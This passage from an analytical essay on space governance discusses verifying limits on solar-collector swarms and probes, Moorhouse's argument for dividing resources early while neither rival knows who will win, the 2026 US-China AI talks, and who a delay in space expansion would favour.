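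A few telescopes spaced around the Sun would spot most of the thin collectors that Stone thinks could hide from Earth, since a collector can't be edge-on to every telescope. Nobody could hide a swarm large enough to matter from such a network for long.

Its purpose would be harder to see. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) reports that American officials accused China in 2025 of practising "dogfighting" in orbit after it moved five of its own spacecraft close to one another. Raju finds no evidence that China was preparing for combat. International law does not explicitly require states to announce such manoeuvres. A craft with a robotic arm looks the same whether it is there to remove debris or to cripple a satellite. Similarly, a refinery that makes solar panels for its own use would look like the beginning of a swarm.

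Inspectors would be most likely to miss small things. A team could design a self-copying machine inside a data centre, and a laser that pushes cargo between planets could also push a probe out of the solar system. If replicators can be as light as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, inspectors would have to open every spacecraft capable of leaving the solar system. Even the existing ban on nuclear weapons in space is hard to check. In May 2026, 59 years after countries signed it, the Secure World Foundation and two partner organisations brought experts together to discuss how to verify it.

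Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on swarms, but they would struggle to enforce Ord's clause against someone determined to send a single probe.

### Why some deals have to come early

Most people who want delay also want to postpone decisions about who gets what. Moorhouse argues that postponing these decisions can go too far, because some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

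He imagines that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so that going from 10 to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, since 100 is midway between 1 and 10,000 in orders of magnitude. An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each 5,000 units, 50 times that amount.

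Now let one side become the favourite. If its chance of winning is p, it will accept nothing below 10,000^p:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Most it would leave the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |

An equal split is possible until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 92 per cent. After that the follower has to accept less and less, and once the leader is certain to win, it has no reason to offer anything. According to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the start of an intelligence explosion may be the last time when rivals are all unsure who will win. RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022) had already suggested writing space rules before anyone knows how the rules will affect them, as the philosopher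 John Rawls proposed for society in general.

The argument depends on both sides being averse to risk. A ruler who values resources in proportion to their quantity would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and so turn down a guaranteed 5,000. Sharing is therefore least attractive to the people with the largest ambitions for the universe.

An agreement would also be easier to sign than to enforce. A country that later found it could take everything would be tempted to do so, and sanctions would not deter it. Moorhouse suggests that each side could hand part of its forces to AI systems that retaliate automatically, or that both could build a joint force run by AI systems bound to the agreement. Each side would have to trust that the other's systems worked as described. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would succeed, but is "more hopeful than not".

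Poor countries could also foolishly sell their claims to other stars for very little. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for very little. Moorhouse would guard against this by limiting how much anyone can sign away and by providing ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. He also suggests that early deals could settle only who owns resources and leave their use for later. For example, two powers could agree now to take half of the solar system each, while letting the rules for using it expire every few years. This approach would reconcile much of his position with MacAskill's.

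### The 2026 talks on AI

Governments and companies spent much of 2026 discussing how to slow AI itself. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

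The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI that month in Shenzhen. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Two months earlier, the countries had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026).

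None of the reported terms concerns resources beyond Earth. The talks could still delay expansion more than a space treaty would, because slower AI research means later self-copying factories. But the waits under discussion are short, and even ten of Amodei's longest waits would total only about two and a half years. Governments that want a longer delay in space will need to ask for it separately. The new dialogue would be a natural place for two countries that might each win to promise not to take the Sun.

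Relations in space are worse. Raju reports that the United States and Israel opposed the 2025 version of the UN's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space, and that China and Russia condemned the American plan to put interceptors in orbit. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, argue that Cold War institutions no longer work in space. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, proposes a conference of the Outer Space Treaty's members, which would at least give them a place to negotiate.

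Countries can still reach narrow agreements. In November 2026 the International Telecommunication Union adopted a resolution on radio frequencies for lunar exploration that China, Russia and Brazil had submitted, according to Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026). Radio interference hurts everybody, so each country gains by following the rules even if it is ahead. A limit on solar collectors, however, would require the leader to give something up.

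### Whom a delay would favour

A delay could entrench whoever leads when it begins. The United States already launches far more than anyone else, and a general freeze on new rockets would preserve that advantage. A ban on claiming resources would do the opposite, because rivals could keep building rockets while nobody claimed the Sun. What is frozen therefore matters as much as how long the delay lasts. Enforcement is also a problem, because any authority able to stop every unauthorised launch would be close to controlling access to space.

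The United States leads in launches and might refuse to sign a ban that helps its rivals. It would give up the chance to turn that lead into a permanent share of the solar system, and a ban would conflict with its present policy of encouraging private mining in space. It would have more reason to agree if it feared losing the contest on Earth, or if rivals threatened to attack its launch sites.

Most specialists in space law object more simply that the problem is too remote to spend time on. MacAskill thinks they ignore proposals like his because they consider very rapid expansion almost impossible within the next 10 to 30 years. They may be right about the date, but he expects large-scale settlement to begin only a few years after decision-makers see it coming, and the Outer Space Treaty took more than three years to develop from a 1963 UN declaration. The treaty banned claims to the Moon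 two and a half years before anyone stood on it, when no country had territory there to give up.

A rule that applies only after a specified event imposes little burden if that event never happens. A long, general halt to activity in space would be much more burdensome, and 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* doubts that enough countries would agree to one. It suggests settling the rules in advance instead. The most realistic version would probably be a short promise not to take more than a fixed share of the Sun's output without the others' consent. Inspectors could check compliance, and several countries would have reason to sign while each still feared that another might reach that share first.
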